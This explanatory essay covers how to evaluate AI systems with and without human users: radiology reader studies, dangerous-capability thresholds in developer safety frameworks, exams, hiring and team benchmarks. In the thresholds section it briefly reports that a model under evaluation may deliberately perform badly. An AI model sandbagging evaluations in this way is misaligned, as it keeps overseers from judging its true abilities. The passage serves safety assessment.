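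Two programs with equal scores can help a clinician by different amounts, depending on which tumours they mark. Suppose a clinician finds 80 of 100 tumours alone, and two programs each mark 80. One program marks 15 of the 20 that the clinician misses, and the other marks only 5. If the clinician accepts every correct mark, the total rises to 95 with the first program and 85 with the second.

A program's own score can also make it look less useful than it is. Innolitics, a consultancy, summarises both kinds of test for a program that looks for dark areas around the roots of teeth. The program alone found 66.4 per cent of them. Readers found 16.2 percentage points more with the program than without it, a gain that can't be calculated from the first figure.

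In the usual reader study, several clinicians each read every case with and without the program's marks. If clinicians will see the marks from the start in practice, the FDA recommends two sessions at least four weeks apart, so that they don't remember the images. If they will see the marks only after forming their own view, they can read each image alone and then again immediately with the marks. This is quicker, but the kidney trial suggested that people put less effort into an answer they know they can revise. If the program is meant to act as a second reader, the baseline can be two clinicians instead of one. This is a harder test, because a program may help a clinician and still be less useful than a colleague.

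A clinician's presence doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch an AI program's errors. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a program less safe or effective. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA answered that the true diagnosis may become known only after the program has contributed to a wrong one. With a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the program's mark is correct.

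The FDA's guidance on detection programs does not cover software that declares some patients normal so that no clinician reads their scans. The FDA asks developers of such software to contact it about what evidence they need. A reader study would be of little use for this software, since it is meant to remove the reader.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks with thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer plans to add safeguards or stop. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers check whether a model has reached a threshold. They list ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model can't, they infer that it is probably safe to release.

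Some thresholds concern what people could do with the model's help, and others what the model could do by itself. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had both kinds. A model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological, chemical or similar weapons. It reached another if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

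OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 measured help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem because it captures the total gain even when each model adds only a little to the one before. For AI research, the framework set a lower threshold for help and a higher one for autonomy. A model would reach the lower threshold if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the higher one if it could improve itself through fully automated research.

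A threshold about help requires an uplift trial or a substitute for one, with a person in the setup and a baseline without the model. A threshold about autonomy requires a test of the model with its tools and scaffold and nobody steering it. Neither result can replace the other, because a model that doubles a chemist's output may be unable to finish a project alone, and a model that can work alone may provide no uplift, as with the accountants' tax returns.

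Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can justify a negative result more easily for misuse than for autonomous harm. Evaluators can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, and can train it further, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If skilled evaluators fail with these advantages, attackers without them will probably fail too. For autonomous harm, evaluators can't use the limits of human attackers as a benchmark, so they have to get close to the most that the model can do. They may not know the best way to draw an ability out, and the model may deliberately do badly. The model might also cause the harm by a route that no person would take, in which case its failure on a test task meant to represent that harm proves little. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that it is unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming that a test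 has drawn out all of a model's autonomous abilities.

Risk assessors look for the strongest realistic combination of model, tools and user, while a buyer should test the combination that will be in use. Suppose a model helps people find security flaws in software, and a test contains 100 known flaws.

| Who searches | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's staff, in the scaffold on sale | 5 | 20 |
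| Specialists, in a scaffold they built themselves | 40 | 60 |

The buyer should expect to find 20 flaws, because it doesn't employ the specialists. The risk assessor should plan for 60, because some attackers will be specialists, and should also report the 40 that specialists find without the model, so that nobody credits the model with those. The buyer wastes money if it relies on 60, but an assessor who relies on 20 may approve a model that criminals can use.

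A realistic combination excludes advantages that no attacker would have. If the specialists found 60 flaws only because the test gave them the software's private source code, an outsider couldn't repeat the result. Adding components also doesn't always make a combination stronger. In the computer-based biology trial, models alone often outscored novices who used them, so an assessor who tested only people with the model would have missed the highest scores.

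### Exams and hiring

Examiners, too, can test people with or without an extender. In *Distributed learning*, Heersmink and Knight (2018) describe a Danish pilot, later extended, in which upper secondary students could use most of the internet during exams. In Danish language exams, they had to interpret and evaluate sources. In mathematics exams, they could look up formulas and check their results on calculation websites, but they had to know which formula to look for. They were not allowed to use sites where they could communicate with one another.

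Heersmink and Knight support this approach because they think exams focus too much on the unaided brain. They distinguish three purposes for an exam:

- It can allow a tool as a crutch, which students are expected to outgrow.
- It can treat the tool as part of what the student knows, and test how well the student finds, judges and uses information with it.
- It can deliberately withhold a tool that students normally rely on, to see how they manage.

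The Danish exams mainly serve the second purpose, though a student who looks up a forgotten date is using the internet as a crutch.

Chatbots make exams of this kind harder to defend. A website with formulas leaves the student to choose one and apply it, but a chatbot can do both and write out the reasoning. The Danish rules barred help from other people, presumably because a friend could supply the answers, and a chatbot can now do the same. An exam that allows a chatbot can still test the student if the questions require the student to correct or direct it. Otherwise, students who submit the chatbot's answers will get marks that reflect the chatbot's ability rather than their own.

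The case for testing without AI is strongest when the person must sometimes work without it, must catch its errors, or needs the skill to learn something harder. The case is weaker when it rests only on tradition. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo (2025) warns against preparing people only for tasks that AI can't yet do, since there may soon be none left. He argues that if AI had every human skill, examiners should judge an individual, human or machine, by what they contribute to the teams they will work in.

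An employer could estimate what an applicant contributes when working with an AI by subtracting the AI's solo score from the joint score. Suppose the AI alone gets 75 out of 100 on a work sample, and two people apply for a job.

| Candidate | Alone | With the AI | Added to the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 85 | 10 |
| Ben | 60 | 90 | 15 |

Ben is the better choice if the AI is always available. If it is unavailable for a share q of the work, Ana's expected score is 85 − 5q and Ben's is 90 − 30q. The two are equal when q is 0.2, so Ana is the better choice if more than a fifth of the work must be done without the AI. An employer who ran only one of the tests couldn't make this calculation. If mistakes during an outage are especially harmful, as they would be for a nurse, Ana is the better choice at a smaller share.

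However, the contribution is specific to one AI. If a new version scored 88 alone and the joint scores didn't change, Ana would lower the result by 3 points and Ben would raise it by 2, though neither had become less able. A school that issues certificates meant to last for decades therefore has more reason to include a test without AI than an employer filling a one-year post. Testing both ways takes longer and requires two sets of equally hard questions. The examiner should also supply the AI, or candidates who can afford a better one will have an advantage.

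### Benchmarks for research

AI researchers usually call a problem solved when an AI working alone beats people working alone. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this convention pushes the field towards replacing people, because developers build what benchmarks reward. It also gives developers little reason to improve abilities that matter only when an AI works with people, such as asking a useful question or helping someone to learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier research which found that making an AI more accurate could make a human-AI team perform worse, because people found the more complex system harder to predict. They want researchers to focus on how well people and AI systems work together.

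Their suggested first experiment uses real problems from open-source software projects and has four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Participants would also solve problems unaided before and after. This would provide all the scores needed to calculate uplift and synergy, and show whether people had gained or lost skill. The unaided tests matter because a benchmark that rewarded uplift alone could favour an AI that made its users dependent.

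Like the uplift trials, such experiments are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose testing the AI alone for routine checks, with simulated people while developers refine a design, and with real participants when a system is close to release. They accept that simulated people don't reproduce the tiredness, biases and variety of real ones. Even if an AI did well with simulated users, its developers could therefore misjudge how it would do with real ones.

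Participants also differ, so two laboratories may get different scores for the same AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI an especially important difference between people, and want researchers to measure it first. Riedl and Weidmann have made a start by estimating it. A leaderboard would need either large random samples of people or the same panel for every model, and the panel would get better with practice.

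Tests of teams also matter less where an AI works alone. Most of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came from a single prompt, so we would have learned little from a team score about how the model produced them. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep solo tests and agree that a self-driving car needs them, but they add that the car still shares the road with human drivers and that people monitor the fleet. The monitoring is a good reason to test how the car and its monitors handle an emergency. It would be odd to count the other drivers as part of the car's team, though, because they aren't trying to complete its journey.

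Benchmarks plausibly steer development, but nobody has measured how strongly, or whether team benchmarks would change what companies sell. A more modest reason to run more team benchmarks is that most studies of people using generative AI don't test the AI alone, and ordinary benchmarks leave out the people. Adding the missing condition to either would make it useful for more decisions.

### From the decision to the test

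An evaluator can work out what to test in five steps:

1. Name the decision, including what will happen if the answer is no.
2. List the components that will be present in actual use, such as people, equipment, the model's version, its tools and its scaffold.
3. State which of them someone may remove or replace, and with what.
4. Choose comparisons that change only those components.
5. Report the setup with the score.

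Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let a diagnostic AI work without a doctor. European regulation already allows this for some mammograms. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, writes that a Berlin company's program may now report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. The CE mark covers organised screening but not patients with symptoms. Constantin also notes that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use, so a hospital would need to check which results apply to the mode it plans to adopt.

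The hospital therefore has to decide whether the AI may close the cases it classifies as clearly normal, which is a narrower question than whether the AI is as good as a doctor. If the hospital decides against this, two radiologists will continue to read every mammogram, as is usual in European screening.

The components include the scanners, the staff who position the patients, the program and its cut-off for "clearly normal", any safety checks around it, and the radiologists who read the remaining cases. The hospital plans to remove only the radiologists' reading of the clearly normal cases. It may later replace a scanner or install an update, which would change the setup it had tested.

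For the comparisons, suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The program classifies the examinations of 6,000 women as clearly normal, and 3 of these women have cancer. The figures are invented and leave out false alarms, which a real test would have to count.

| Arrangement | Cancers found in the 6,000 | Cancers found in the other 4,000 | Total | Readings by radiologists |
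|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything without AI | 2 | 48 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Two radiologists read everything, with AI help on the 4,000 | 2 | 52 | 54 | 20,000 |
| AI closes the 6,000, and two radiologists read the rest with its help | 0 | 52 | 52 | 8,000 |

To decide whether the AI should read the clearly normal cases alone, the hospital needs to compare the last two rows, which differ only in who reads those cases. Letting the AI read them alone would save 12,000 readings but miss two cancers that radiologists would have found. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the radiologists would do with the time. A trial that compared only the first and last rows would show a net gain of two cancers found, because the AI finds four more when it assists radiologists but misses two when it replaces them. From that trial, the hospital might wrongly conclude that the gain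 came from letting the AI work alone.

Those two cancers would be hard to detect, because nobody looks at the closed cases. Before removing the radiologists, the hospital could have them read these cases without seeing the program's verdict. It could then follow the patients until their next screening to find cancers that both the radiologists and the program missed. The sample would need to be large, because if 3 in 6,000 closed cases contain cancer, even a sample of 6,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing none. The radiologists should also practise reading ordinary mixtures of cases, since they would have to take over all 10,000 if the program failed.

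The hospital could then report: "On our scanners, this version of the program closed 6,000 of 10,000 screening examinations of women without symptoms. Three of the 6,000 women had cancer, and two radiologists would have found two of those cancers." The hospital would need to test again if it used a different scanner, installed a new version of the program or changed the program's cut-off.
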